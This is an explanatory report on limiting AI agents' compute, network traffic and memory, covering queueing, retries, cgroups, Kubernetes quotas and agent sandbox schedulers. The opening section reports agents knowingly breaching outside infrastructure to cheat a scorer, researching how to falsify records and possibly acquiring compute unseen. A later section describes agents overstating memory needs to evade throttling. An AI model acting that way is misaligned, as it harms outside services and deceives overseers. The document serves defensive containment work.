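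Unclear instructions can't explain everything that happened at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. A clearer statement of the task's boundaries would have told them nothing new. The agents joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and because they tended to help their peers.

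This happens at more than one company. Of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involve both deception and overreach, meaning the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

But overreaching knowingly is different from having a drive to accumulate resources. The coordinator on OpenAI's message board sent agents into Hugging Face's network partly to look for a connection to the machines that ran its test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, despite the access the group had gained. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of budget. The agents did research ways to falsify their records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people.

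METR (2026) says that, outside artificial scenarios, it knows of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is useful evidence, but it is limited to what METR could see. In the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating AI companies could withdraw without public notice and redact non-public information. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. METR therefore hasn't ruled out that some agents use extra compute and network to gain long-term power.

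The evidence best fits an explanation somewhere in between. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and they acquired access when the intended route failed. This explanation is imperfect, because some agents ruined their own runs to gather information for the others. Clearer instructions would probably prevent much of the waste by agents like Ash. They may also help with agents that already recognize they are out of bounds, but there is less reason to rely on them.

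### Why a lower rate is not a limit

OpenAI's production set-up combines a harness (its word for the runtime) with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. The system prompts in Codex, its coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that this set-up could cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold, compared with the simple, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models.

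This large effect suggests that agents do respond to better instructions. However, OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Its report credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The report also gives the 100-fold reduction without the underlying rates, so the remaining risk could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

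Suppose the rate of compromise fell from 10% of runs to 0.1%. The chance of at least one compromise in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability of a compromise in each run. With p at 0.1%, that chance is 63% after 1,000 runs and more than 99% after 5,000. For comparison, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July.

The formula also assumes that agents act independently, but the agents on the message board did not. A lower rate makes the first compromise less likely, but it doesn't limit how many agents follow or how much damage they can do. A firewall rule that blocks a destination applies to every agent behind it while the rule holds, including the one in a thousand that ignores its instructions.

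OpenAI's evaluation also measures only compromises, so it wouldn't count an agent that stays within its task but runs a test on every processor core or leaves a script running for a month. The result applies only to agents that use the production set-up. The agents in July didn't use it, and a company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model may write its own system prompt and runtime.

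## How can an agent's traffic harm people outside the organisation?

An agent can slow or stop an outside service by sending more requests than the service can handle. It can also waste strangers' time with scans, messages and uploads, or its server can relay someone else's hostile traffic. Most of these harms require no bad intent, and the agent's owner may never notice them, because traffic that is trivial for a cloud server to send can overwhelm a small website.

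### Routes to outside harm

Accidental overload is the simplest case. Suppose a developer asks an agent to check every link in a product catalogue, and 5,000 of the links lead to one small supplier's website. A person would need about two working days to click through them. Each request is legitimate, but a script written by the agent can send all 5,000 within a minute, or about 83 a second.

A load test sends a system heavy traffic to find out how much it can handle. It does harm when it hits the wrong system, for example because an old settings file still points to a partner's live service. A correctly aimed test can also send traffic to outside services. If each checkout calls an outside address-lookup service three times, a test that runs 200 checkouts a second sends 600 requests a second to a company that doesn't know about the test.

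Scanning means contacting many addresses to find out which machines and services respond. An agent may do this for an ordinary reason, such as having lost the address of a database. A scan often uses little bandwidth, but security staff at the other end may mistake it for the start of an attack and spend hours investigating. They may also block the address it came from, which cuts off everyone else at the company who shares that address.

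Unwanted messages and uploads mostly take up people's time. One bug report a minute puts little load on a network, but it adds up to 1,440 reports a day, which would take 48 hours to read at two minutes each. An upload can also do damage without any further traffic from the agent, as happened when outside machines installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded.

Finally, the server can become a relay. OpenAI's agents ran relays in other people's accounts, and an intruder who breaks into a staging server with open egress can run one there. The victim sees only the relay's address, so complaints go to the relay's owner.

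### Why a few extra requests can stall a service

Delay doesn't rise in proportion to traffic. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is:

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

If a service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 60, the mean time a request spends waiting and being handled is 1/(100 − 60) = 1/40 of a second, or 25 milliseconds. Several agents then start using the service, and each adds one request a second.

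| Agents | Requests per second | Mean time in system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 ms |
| 20 | 80 | 50 ms |
| 30 | 90 | 100 ms |
| 35 | 95 | 200 ms |
| 39 | 99 | 1,000 ms |
| 40 | 100 | no limit |

With 35 agents, traffic is up by 58% and the delay is eight times as long. With 40, arrivals equal capacity and the queue grows without bound, because requests arrive irregularly. The service is sometimes briefly idle, and the capacity unused in those moments can't serve the next burst.

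The service's original users wait as long as the agents do. Each agent's owner would see only one request a second, which looks harmless.

The formula assumes that one server handles requests one at a time, that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that handling times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution with a fixed mean (here 10 milliseconds). It also assumes that the queue has unlimited room, that senders never give up, and that the system has had time to settle.

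Real services break most of these assumptions. If several workers share the load, the queue stays short until traffic is closer to capacity, but it still grows without bound as traffic approaches capacity. Agents also tend to send requests in bursts, for example when a test starts 50 workers at once, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts. Real queues also have a maximum length, so an overloaded service starts refusing requests. The exact delays in milliseconds are therefore unreliable, but the sharp rise near capacity does occur in real services.

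### How retries make overload worse

In the model, each request arrives once, but real programs usually resend a request that returns an error or gets no answer within a set time.

Suppose the service in the example, with its 60 requests a second, freezes for a few seconds. Every waiting program gives up and immediately tries once more. The 60 new requests a second become 120 arrivals, 20 more than the service can handle, so the queue grows, later requests time out, and those programs retry too. The overload can continue long after the fault has gone, until new demand falls below 50 requests a second or the service starts discarding requests. This assumes that the service keeps working on requests whose senders have given up, as many services do.

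The usual remedy is for a program to wait a random time before each retry and to raise the maximum wait after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. Longer waits reduce the number of retries per second. The waits are random because many programs tend to fail at the same moment, and if they all waited exactly 32 seconds, they would all retry together. If 1,000 programs each pick a random moment within the 32 seconds, they add about 31 requests a second, which fits within the 40 the service has to spare.

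Delays only help with retries. If new requests alone exceed capacity, reducing them requires a cap on the sending rate.

Agents can retry on top of software that already retries. If a library tries each request four times and the agent then runs the same command five times, the service receives 20 requests while the agent's record shows only five failures. The agent's own retries happen to be spaced slightly apart because the model takes time to write each response, but a script written by the agent retries without delay unless the agent includes one. Building the delay into the tools or a proxy is therefore safer than relying on the model to add it. SPARTA's *SC-5(1)*, guidance from the Aerospace Corporation for spacecraft operators, lists limits on retransmission among its measures against denial of service, since repeated sending can worsen congestion.

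### How much load agents put on websites

Automated traffic now makes up about half of web traffic in some large samples, but identifiable agents seem to be a small part of it. Fastly sees requests to many sites because it runs a content delivery network, which stores copies of websites on servers close to their readers. Its *AI traffic grew 6.5x faster than human traffic this year* (2026) divides AI traffic into crawlers and fetchers. Crawlers run around the clock and read the web in bulk, mainly to collect training data. Fetchers get a page because a user has just asked an assistant or agent for something.

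AI requests on that network grew by about 30% from January to May 2026. In May, 85% of them came from crawlers and 15% from fetchers. Fastly says machines make close to half of all requests, so fetchers made at most about 7.5% of the total, even if every machine request came from an AI system.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Fastly's competitor Cloudflare, gives agents a bigger role. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) quotes his announcement that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the first time because agent traffic was growing so fast. According to FlowingData, bots had made up 30% of traffic nine months earlier. Fastly had already counted 49% in January, so the two companies probably define a bot differently.

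Other data give little support to the idea that agents are driving the growth. Fetchers' share of AI bot traffic on Fastly's network seems to have fallen since mid-2025, when it was about 20% (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Akamai, which also runs a delivery network, saw AI bot traffic rise by 185 million requests a day in December 2025 while agent traffic declined. Akamai's growth figures are a little odd, though, because they seem to imply that its top 20 customers started with more AI bot traffic than all its customers combined.

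Traffic that is a small share of the total can still overwhelm one site. SiliconANGLE reports that a single fetcher sent one website up to 39,000 requests a minute, with effects like those of a denial-of-service attack, although nobody intended one. That is 650 requests a second, six and a half times the capacity of the service in the queueing example. The figure comes from Fastly (2025), which counts the systems behind ChatGPT and Perplexity as fetchers, so the peak probably combined requests for many users.

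AI requests also tend to put more load on a website's own servers than human requests do. When many people want the same page, the delivery network can send them a cached copy, but requests for rarely visited or very recent pages must go to the site's own servers. Fastly found that more than 51% of AI requests reached those servers in May 2026, compared with less than 9% of human requests. At those rates, 35 AI requests load the servers about as much as 200 human ones. Fastly sells services for managing such traffic, but it explains its method and used a fixed group of customers, so new customers can't account for the growth.

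*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports a similar pattern at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Bots accounted for 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. They also crawled Wikimedia's bug tracker and code-review site, which few readers visit.

Mueller and colleagues report that when the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day. Wikimedia could manage that, but many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

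People caused that surge, but Mueller and colleagues blame bots for using up the spare capacity beforehand. The bandwidth used to download media files had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of scraping. In the queueing example, this would be like going from 60 to 90 requests a second before the busy day starts.

A Wikipedia volunteer replied under the article that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk copy of its media files for over a decade, so scrapers had no considerate way to get them. Mueller answered that bots also scrape material Wikimedia does offer in bulk. Both points seem fair. An agent that needs thousands of pages from one site should look for a bulk download first.

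The site's defences can also harm people. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) explains that by March 2026 about a third of requests to Wikimedia's APIs came from unidentified senders, and that the foundation introduced limits across all its projects. The foundation set the limits as high as it could and exempted many community bots, but a volunteer complained on the mailing list Wikitech-l (2026) that rate limits had heavily restricted every editing tool they had once recommended in a talk.

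All these counts depend on telling bots from people, which is getting harder. Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* describes how some crawlers give false identities, get around rate limits and ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site lists pages that bots should leave alone. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, large numbers of bots built to look human distorted Wikipedia's visitor figures in May and June 2025. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* puts traffic with no identifying features in a separate "grey zone". An agent that uses an ordinary browser may therefore be counted as a person, which makes the 7.5% ceiling less certain.

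### How much load agents put on package registries

Agents that install software add load to package registries, the public services from which programs download ready-made code. A package manager sends much the same request whether a developer or an agent runs it, so nobody has a good count of how much of this traffic comes from agents.

Python's package registry, PyPI, handles more than six billion requests a day, or about 13 billion including file downloads (PyPI, 2026). Six billion a day is roughly 70,000 a second, so 35 agents each sending one request a second would make no visible difference. Package files are also easy to cache. Fastly answers most requests from stored copies, and only about one in 70 reaches PyPI's own servers.

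At PyPI, the Python package index, the harm comes from the total traffic. PyPI's computing on Amazon's cloud cost 69% more in July 2026 than a year earlier, after rising by 25% over the previous eight years. PyPI names agents that install packages as one cause, along with more Python code and more automated builds, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Downloads can't fully explain the increase, since Amazon's servers mainly handle requests that Fastly, PyPI's content delivery network, can't answer from its cache. PyPI was also setting up a new cluster to move its servers to, which may have added to the bill. Donated credits cover nearly all of the bill, but only one person works full time on the infrastructure.

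OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement by the main registries and their funders, projects more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026 and says that AI coding agents are adding to the pressure. The Rust Foundation puts the 2025 total at close to 10 trillion, so these round figures are too imprecise to show how fast the total is growing, let alone how much of the growth comes from agents. The registries also have an interest in the claim because they are asking companies for money.

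Uploads give a clearer signal. PyPI gained 130,000 new packages in 2025, or about 356 a day, and OpenSSF puts the figure for 2026 at nearly 900 a day. Some of these packages are presumably useful, but the registry has to check for malicious ones. Reports of security problems are also rising, and the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees handles them along with maintenance and new features.

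Much of the wasteful downloading from package registries predates agents. The registries' first joint letter, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), criticises companies' build systems and security scanners that run without caching or rate limits. *Open Is Not Costless*, from Sonatype, which runs the main Java registry, also attributes waste to respectable organisations that download the same files repeatedly. Sonatype sells package-caching software, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But PyPI gives a similar example of a popular build tool whose unnecessary requests multiplied across thousands of projects until its developers fixed it. An agent that rebuilds its sandbox from scratch for every task wastes downloads in the same way, probably more often.

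### What the operator has to do

The people who run these services mostly make modest requests. PyPI asks companies to cache their installs, which it says usually takes about six lines of configuration. A local cache moves the load onto the company's own systems, though, where a shared package server can become overloaded, as OpenAI's did in July. Wikimedia asks developers to identify their programs and gives higher limits to those that do. According to a comment under Mueller and colleagues' article, its rules for robots in April 2025 allowed two simultaneous media downloads and 25 megabits a second in total. That is about 270 gigabytes a day, enough for almost any development task.

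NIST, the US standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. Control SC-5(1) requires an organisation to restrict "the ability of individuals" to launch denial-of-service attacks against other systems. The organisation specifies which attacks the control covers. myctrl.tools' *SC-5(1) Restrict Ability To Attack Other Systems* reproduces the guidance, which says that the mechanisms commonly used for such attacks should be unavailable and that the concern is hostile insiders and outside intruders.

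This wording covers an intruder who uses a staging server as a relay. It fits an agent's accidental flood badly, because it refers to attacks by individuals. An organisation could fix this by writing "floods from automated software, whether or not anyone intends them" into the blank. The practical measures are much the same with or without this change. An older version of the guidance, available on STIG Viewer, suggests limiting excessive use of resources and blocking outbound traffic to potential targets with devices at the network's edge. NIST's principle of least privilege, in the same catalogue, applies to agents more directly, because under it each system component should have only the privileges its functions need.

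Auditors need something more specific to check. ATO Pathways lists technical settings that implement SC-5(1), including one that makes a network switch block outgoing packets with an illegitimate source address. This filtering goes back to Ferguson and Senie's *Network Ingress Filtering* (2000), which network engineers know as BCP 38.

Every packet carries a source address, which the sender can forge. Ferguson and Senie ask internet providers and companies to check this address where a network joins the wider internet. The router there should forward a packet only if its source address belongs to the network behind the router, and drop it otherwise. Administrators should log the dropped packets. With this check in place, the victim of a flood of traffic can trace it to the right network, and is less likely to block an innocent organisation whose address the sender forged.

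Ferguson and Senie say the filter does "absolutely nothing" against floods from valid addresses. An ordinary web request needs a reply, so it has to carry a real address, and the filter would have let through every overload described above. The filter is still useful on a network with agents, because forging an address on a Linux server generally requires administrator rights, which agents often hold. They consider all network administrators responsible for not becoming "the unwitting source" of an attack.

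AWS's *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy*, which covers the virtual servers that Amazon rents out, allows stress tests that send a large volume of traffic to a specific, intended target that can be expected to handle the load. A test that deliberately tries to overwhelm its target counts as a simulated denial-of-service attack, and AWS bans high-volume network simulations of that kind from these servers. An agent told to raise the load until a service fails could therefore move from a permitted stress test to a banned attack simulation.

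Customers who want such a simulation must follow AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy*. An approved testing company must run it against a target in the customer's own account that has Amazon's paid DDoS protection. Unless AWS grants an exception, the traffic may not exceed 20 gigabits or 50,000 requests a second, and it may not start from an AWS machine, which rules out an agent running the simulation from a rented Amazon server.

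AWS says it may slow traffic from permitted stress tests when it surges above 25 or 100 gigabits a second, depending on the route. These thresholds are far too high to protect a small service. If each request and its response came to 10 kilobytes, the service in the queueing example would reach its limit of 100 requests a second at 8 megabits a second. The lower AWS threshold is more than 3,000 times that, so an operator who waits for the cloud host to step in will usually have overloaded the service long before then.

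## How are processor time, memory and processes limited?

On a Linux server, the kernel limits an agent's compute through control groups, or cgroups. A control group is a set of processes. The kernel tracks the group's total processor time, memory, disk traffic and process count, and can cap each of them. Container software also uses control groups, so most sandboxes have the same settings. Choosing the limits is difficult because a coding agent may need very little memory for minutes and then several gigabytes for a second or two.

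### The tree of groups

Control groups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one group. The administrator of a staging server might create a group called `agents`, add one group inside it for each agent, and start each agent's runtime in its own group.

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation for the current version of control groups, describes two rules that make them useful for containing agents. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, so test workers, compilers and background scripts end up in the agent's group without anyone listing them. A limit on a group also covers every group below it. If `agents` has a limit of 16 GB and someone sets a 64 GB limit on one agent's group inside it, that agent still can't use more than 16 GB.

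The limits of the inner groups can add up to more than the outer group's limit. Four agents limited to 8 GB each can share an outer limit of 16 GB, assuming they won't all need their full amount at once. If their combined use reaches 16 GB, the kernel may kill a process that belongs to an agent well within its own limit.

Every limit in a new control group starts at "max", which means no limit. An agent should start in its group rather than be moved there after it causes trouble. Heo notes that memory a process already holds when it moves still counts toward its old group's usage. The limits work only if the agent can't change them, and a process running as root on the host normally can.

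### What each limit does

The setting `cpu.max` consists of a quota and a period, both in microseconds:

cores allowed = quota / period

A quota of 200,000 microseconds over a period of 100,000 lets the group use 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds of real time, which is equivalent to two cores. If a runaway build starts eight compilers on an eight-core server, they use up the quota in about 25 milliseconds, and the kernel pauses the whole group for the other 75. A build that needs 80 seconds of processor time then takes 40 seconds instead of 10, and on average six cores remain free for everyone else. A less strict setting, `cpu.weight`, divides processor time only when groups compete for it, so an agent can still use the whole of an idle machine.

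Pausing a process doesn't free its memory, so memory has two thresholds. When a group exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel slows its processes and tries to reclaim memory by dropping cached file data or, if the server has swap space, by moving idle data to disk. It doesn't kill any processes, and the group's memory use can keep rising. `memory.max` is a hard limit. If the group reaches it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer kills a process in the group.

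A build that runs 16 compilers at 600 MB each needs 9.6 GB of memory. If `memory.high` is 6 GB and `memory.max` is 8 GB, the kernel slows the build down above 6 GB and kills a process in its group at 8 GB. It usually kills the process using the most memory, which could be the agent's own runtime if that runs in the same group. Another setting makes the kernel kill the whole group, so that part of the build isn't left running.

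`pids.max` caps the number of processes and threads, which matters most when a faulty script keeps copying itself. If every process copies itself each hundredth of a second, one becomes 512 in less than a tenth of a second. Without a cap, the copies would soon use up the server's process numbers, and nobody could start a program, including the administrator trying to stop them. If `pids.max` is 512, attempts to copy fail once that number is reached.

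The 512 copies still run and try to create more, though, so the group also needs a processor limit. An administrator who kills them one by one may never finish, because a surviving copy can replace each one killed. Heo describes a command file, `cgroup.kill`, that ends every process in a group and the groups below it, including copies made while the command runs.

The last setting, `io.max`, limits how fast a group can read from or write to a given disk, in bytes or operations per second. It stops a build that writes huge temporary files from slowing the disk for everyone.

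### Disk space, GPUs and running time

Limiting how fast an agent writes to disk delays the disk filling up but doesn't prevent it. A program stuck in a loop, writing 500 MB of log entries a second, fills 100 GB of free space in 200 seconds. With `io.max` set to 20 MB a second, it takes 83 minutes. A disk quota caps the total space that a user or directory can occupy, and writes that would exceed the quota fail. Giving the agent a separate virtual disk of fixed size has the same effect and is often easier to set up.

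Control groups have no equivalent of `cpu.max` for GPUs. Administrators usually give a container whole GPUs or none, although some data-centre models can be split into fixed partitions. An agent can run any computation on the GPU capacity it is given, including the kind of cryptocurrency mining that Alibaba's team found with ROME. The best limit is therefore to attach GPUs only to tasks that need them.

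None of these settings ends a program that stays within its limits, so the background scripts that Ash left running could have continued indefinitely under all of them. A wall-clock timeout ends work after a set amount of real time. Simple timeouts often miss background processes that have detached from the original command, so killing the whole control group at the deadline is safer. The timeout also caps total processor time. An agent limited to two cores for two hours can use at most four core-hours.

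Each run needs an overall deadline as well as a timeout on each command, because an agent whose test times out may run it again. With a limit of 10 minutes per command and 50 steps per run, an agent could keep the server busy for more than eight hours.

### Kubernetes limits

Kubernetes sets most of these limits from a configuration file. A developer can set a request and a limit for each container. Kubernetes uses the request to choose a machine with enough room, and the kernel enforces the limit. A limit of two processors typically becomes a quota of 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000-microsecond period, and a memory limit becomes `memory.max`. A container with no limits can use whatever the machine has free.

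Unlike the other limits, the process limit for each pod can't be set in a container's configuration by a developer. Administrators set it on the machines that run the pods. Kubernetes enforces the limit on temporary disk space by checking usage from time to time and removing any pod that has gone over, so a pod that writes quickly can exceed the limit before the next check.

Limits on each container don't stop an agent from creating more containers. Suppose an agent has permission to create pods and starts 100 of them, each limited to two processors and 4 GB of memory. Every pod stays within its limits, but together they can use 200 processors and 400 GB. Many cloud clusters add machines automatically when pods don't fit, so people may not notice the extra use until the bill arrives.

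A resource quota on a namespace, which is a named division of a cluster, caps the total for all pods in it. If the quota is 16 processors, the agent can start eight two-processor pods, and the control plane rejects the ninth. Quotas can also cap memory, storage, GPUs and the number of pods. Each agent should preferably have its own namespace, because an agent that shares one with a team can use up the team's quota.

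### How much memory a coding agent uses

To choose sensible limits, an administrator needs to know what agents normally use. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on SWE-rebench, a collection of real software tasks. The agent used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU for 111 different tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's cloud service for 33 of the same tasks. Each run had its own container with no limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory.

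The agents used little processor time, averaging 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM. They spent much of their time waiting for the model. Memory use started at about 185 MB, nearly all of it for the agent's runtime, and rose in bursts when the agent ran demanding commands. These bursts typically lasted one or two seconds. Operations with the version-control program Git added 13.5 MB on average, while the largest 5% of bursts from tests added 518 MB or more with Haiku.

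The most extreme task involved pydicom, a medical imaging library. Its memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average, then returned to about 230 MB within seconds. Zheng and colleagues compare this ratio with typical values of 1.5 to 3 for other kinds of cloud software, but 15.4 is the highest ratio from 144 runs, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. They measured memory once per second, so they may have missed the peaks of some bursts.

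Agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks, with up to 56 repetitions. Most of this may be normal work, since programmers also rerun tests while they fix a bug. But the repeated runs didn't always release their memory, and in the worst case 502 MB built up, so a memory limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for later ones.

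Past runs are a poor guide to how much time and memory the next one will need. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks, and the number of exchanges with the model was almost no use for predicting it. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time. That is only one task, but such variation is common with language models.

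Lighter work needs much less memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a sandbox for tasks such as mathematics, chemistry and reading long documents. Each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. A 4 GB limit would be more than these tasks need, but Claude Code would barely start with only 200 MB.

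### Fitting agents onto a 128 GB machine

Suppose a company wants to run many agents on a 128 GB machine, and all of them behave like the pydicom run. If it reserves the peak of 4,060 MB for each agent, 31 agents fit. Together they use about 8 GB on average, so about 94% of the memory sits idle. If it instead sets each agent's hard limit at the average of 264 MB, 484 agents fit, but the kernel kills processes as soon as an agent runs a heavy test.

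In this set-up, Claude Code runs inside the container, so if a kill ends the run, the agent loses its conversation with the model and has to start again, perhaps with a different approach. Restarting can also add a lot of time, since preparing the container and starting the agent took 31% to 48% of the total task time. Zheng and colleagues say that the lost context can't be saved or moved elsewhere. That seems too strong, because a runtime outside the container would survive the kill, and so might one that regularly writes its conversation to disk.

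One compromise is to run more than 31 agents and rely on their bursts happening at different times. According to Zheng and colleagues, peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time. Suppose each agent uses 4,060 MB for 2% of the time and 185 MB otherwise. Its average use is then 262 MB, almost exactly the measured average. With 100 agents, the 185 MB baselines take 18.5 GB, and the remaining memory has room for 28 bursts at once. On average, only two agents are in a burst at any moment. If the bursts are independent, more than 28 at once will practically never happen.

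Agents' bursts aren't always independent, however. In the measured runs, memory use peaked on average about 65% of the way through a task, so agents that start together tend to peak at similar times. If a scheduled job sends the same code change to 100 agents at once and they all run the test suite together, they need 406 GB. Sharing memory therefore also requires a plan for when agents need more than is available.

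### A group for every tool call

The AgentCgroup software puts a small wrapper around the shell. Each time the agent runs a command, the wrapper creates a temporary control group inside the agent's group, runs the command there, and records its peak memory and running time. A Git command and a test suite can then have different limits, and slowing the tests doesn't slow the agent's runtime.

When memory runs short, AgentCgroup first delays low-priority commands that request more. If that isn't enough, it freezes them, and it kills them only as a last resort. It makes these decisions inside the kernel because ordinary monitoring programs take tens of milliseconds to react. Memory use in the measured runs could grow by up to 3 GB a second, or 150 MB in 50 milliseconds.

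The agent can also declare, before running a command, whether it expects high or low memory use, and the wrapper sets `memory.high` for that call accordingly. If the kernel kills the command or slows it too much, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. Unlike ordinary software, which would just fail again, an agent that reads this message might run one test file instead of the whole suite.

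The evidence that AgentCgroup works is thin so far. Zheng and colleagues replayed three memory traces at 50 times normal speed, one with high priority and two copies of another with low priority. Together they needed about 1,233 MB. When only 1,100 MB was available, the kernel killed one of them without AgentCgroup. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. When 1,300 MB was available, the slowest 5% of the high-priority task's memory requests took at least 50 milliseconds with AgentCgroup, compared with at least 71 without it.

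A recording can't declare its needs or respond to a message, so this test covers only the delays, not the exchange with the agent, which is the most original part. The software also needed kernel changes that were still under review. An administrator can get some of the benefit without those changes by using standard control groups to give each tool call its own group and `memory.max`.

### Predicting and swapping

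Companies have a growing reason to run more agents on each machine. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that processors and memory for sandboxes made up between 16% and 74% of the total cost of running agents on one set of terminal tasks, with the highest share for the cheapest model. It also confirms that reserving every sandbox's full allocation is wasteful. In one experiment, a machine that did this used 23% of its processor capacity on average and never more than a fifth of its memory.

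The TideSand system decides when each tool call may start. It places a proxy between the agent and the model, and when the model's response contains a heavy tool call, the proxy holds the response back until enough processor capacity is free. The delay looks to the agent like a slow model. TideSand predicts a call's needs from the largest of the last three heavy calls in the same sandbox. When memory runs low, it selects sandboxes that are waiting for the model, moves their memory to disk, and reads it back before their next call.

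The aim is to keep tool calls running at their normal speed, which matters when an agent measures performance. Li and colleagues rescored the speed of agent-written programs under different policies. When sandboxes competed freely for the machine, scores differed from those under full reservation by 77% on average, and by much more for some tasks. With TideSand, the average difference was 4%. An agent investigating a slow checkout on a crowded staging server could mistake contention for inefficient code and rewrite code that was only waiting for a processor. Throttling through `cpu.max` can cause the same mistake.

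TideSand completed between 3.8 and 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation did. If the machine still overloads, TideSand can stop some calls, restore their sandboxes to a saved state and rerun the calls later. This happened to fewer than 0.5% of calls in the tests. But restoring a sandbox doesn't undo anything outside it. If the checkout test had already sent an order to a real warehouse, rerunning it would send another.

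*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) manages memory more aggressively by shutting down idle sandboxes completely. A separate controller keeps the conversation with the model, and the agent's files stay on disk, so TenonAgent can rebuild the sandbox when the next action is ready. It shuts a sandbox down only if nothing important is still running inside, which was the case at 93% of the pauses between actions in software tasks and at all of them in scientific tasks.

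Before each action, TenonAgent predicts its average and peak memory and sets aside an amount between the two:

memory set aside = (1 − α) × average + α × peak

Here α is the share of the memory budget that running actions have claimed. If they have claimed 3 GB of a 6 GB budget, α is 0.5, and an action with a predicted average of 0.5 GB and a peak of 2 GB counts as 1.25 GB. As α rises, the estimate moves closer to the predicted peak. If the sandboxes' memory use still grows too quickly, TenonAgent withholds processor time from some of them, since a process that isn't running can't allocate more memory.

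In the tests of TenonAgent, no run failed even when the combined peak memory use of all submitted tasks was 8.6 times the machine's memory. The tasks arrived in a short burst and TenonAgent made many of them wait, so they did not all run at once. On a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory, it finished a batch of scientific tasks in 7.9 minutes, compared with 43.4 minutes when nothing managed memory and failed tasks had to restart.

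AgentCgroup took 293 minutes on the same batch, far longer than with no management. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a fixed `memory.high` of 400 MB for tasks classed as low. Commands that needed more kept hitting the threshold, and the kernel spent its time reclaiming memory that they needed again immediately. Throttling can stall a command in this way, which can be worse than killing it if nobody notices.

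The comparison is still unfair to AgentCgroup. The 400 MB figure comes from AgentCgroup's small evaluation, where the low-priority traces peaked at 406 MB, and was not meant for large scientific datasets. The tests also replayed recorded actions, so no agent could read the error message and try something smaller. Li and colleagues also compared TideSand with AgentCgroup, but the version of AgentCgroup they used had no separate group for each tool call. Nobody seems to have tested the full AgentCgroup design against either of the other systems.

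### When an agent misstates its needs

These three systems exist to save money. Whether they also protect the machine depends on what happens when the information they rely on is wrong.

AgentCgroup is the most exposed because it accepts the agent's own declarations. An agent that declares high memory use before every command gets the loosest threshold each time, without penalty. It could learn to do this without being malicious, because if training rewards only success, an agent that is never throttled will tend to do at least as well as one that declares its needs accurately. Declaring too little does less harm to others, since it mostly slows the agent's own command.

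TideSand and TenonAgent predict resource use without asking the agent, but their predictions can also be wrong. TenonAgent missed 17% of the actions that used more than 1 GB. Its predictions rely partly on how the agent words its actions, so the agent can influence them. TideSand predicts low use for a sandbox whose last three heavy calls were small. It saves a restorable state only before calls that it expects to use at least half of their processor limit, so it can't roll back a call that unexpectedly exceeds that level.

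A hard limit on an outer control group doesn't depend on any of these estimates. If an agent's group has a `memory.max` of 8 GB, the agent can't get more than 8 GB, even if it declares high memory use for every command. In their experiments, Li and colleagues put all the sandboxes in one group limited to 56 of the machine's 64 cores and 112 GiB of memory, and kept the remaining cores for the software that controlled the sandboxes. A wrong prediction could slow the agents inside that group, but it couldn't take those cores from the control software.

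Agents that share an outer group are still exposed to each other, so a company should not put an untrusted agent in the same group as work it cares about. None of the three papers tested an agent that misstated its needs, either deliberately or by mistake. TenonAgent's evaluation included some live agents, which finished faster with about the same accuracy, but they had no reason to work around the limits.

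For one or two agents on a staging server, predicting memory use is hardly worth the effort. The administrator can measure the peak of a few normal tasks, set `memory.max` somewhat above it, put the runtime and its tool calls in separate groups, and leave the unused memory idle. At 4 or 5 GB per agent this costs little, but a company with a thousand agents would pay for several terabytes of memory that mostly sits unused.

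## How are traffic, tool calls and spending capped?

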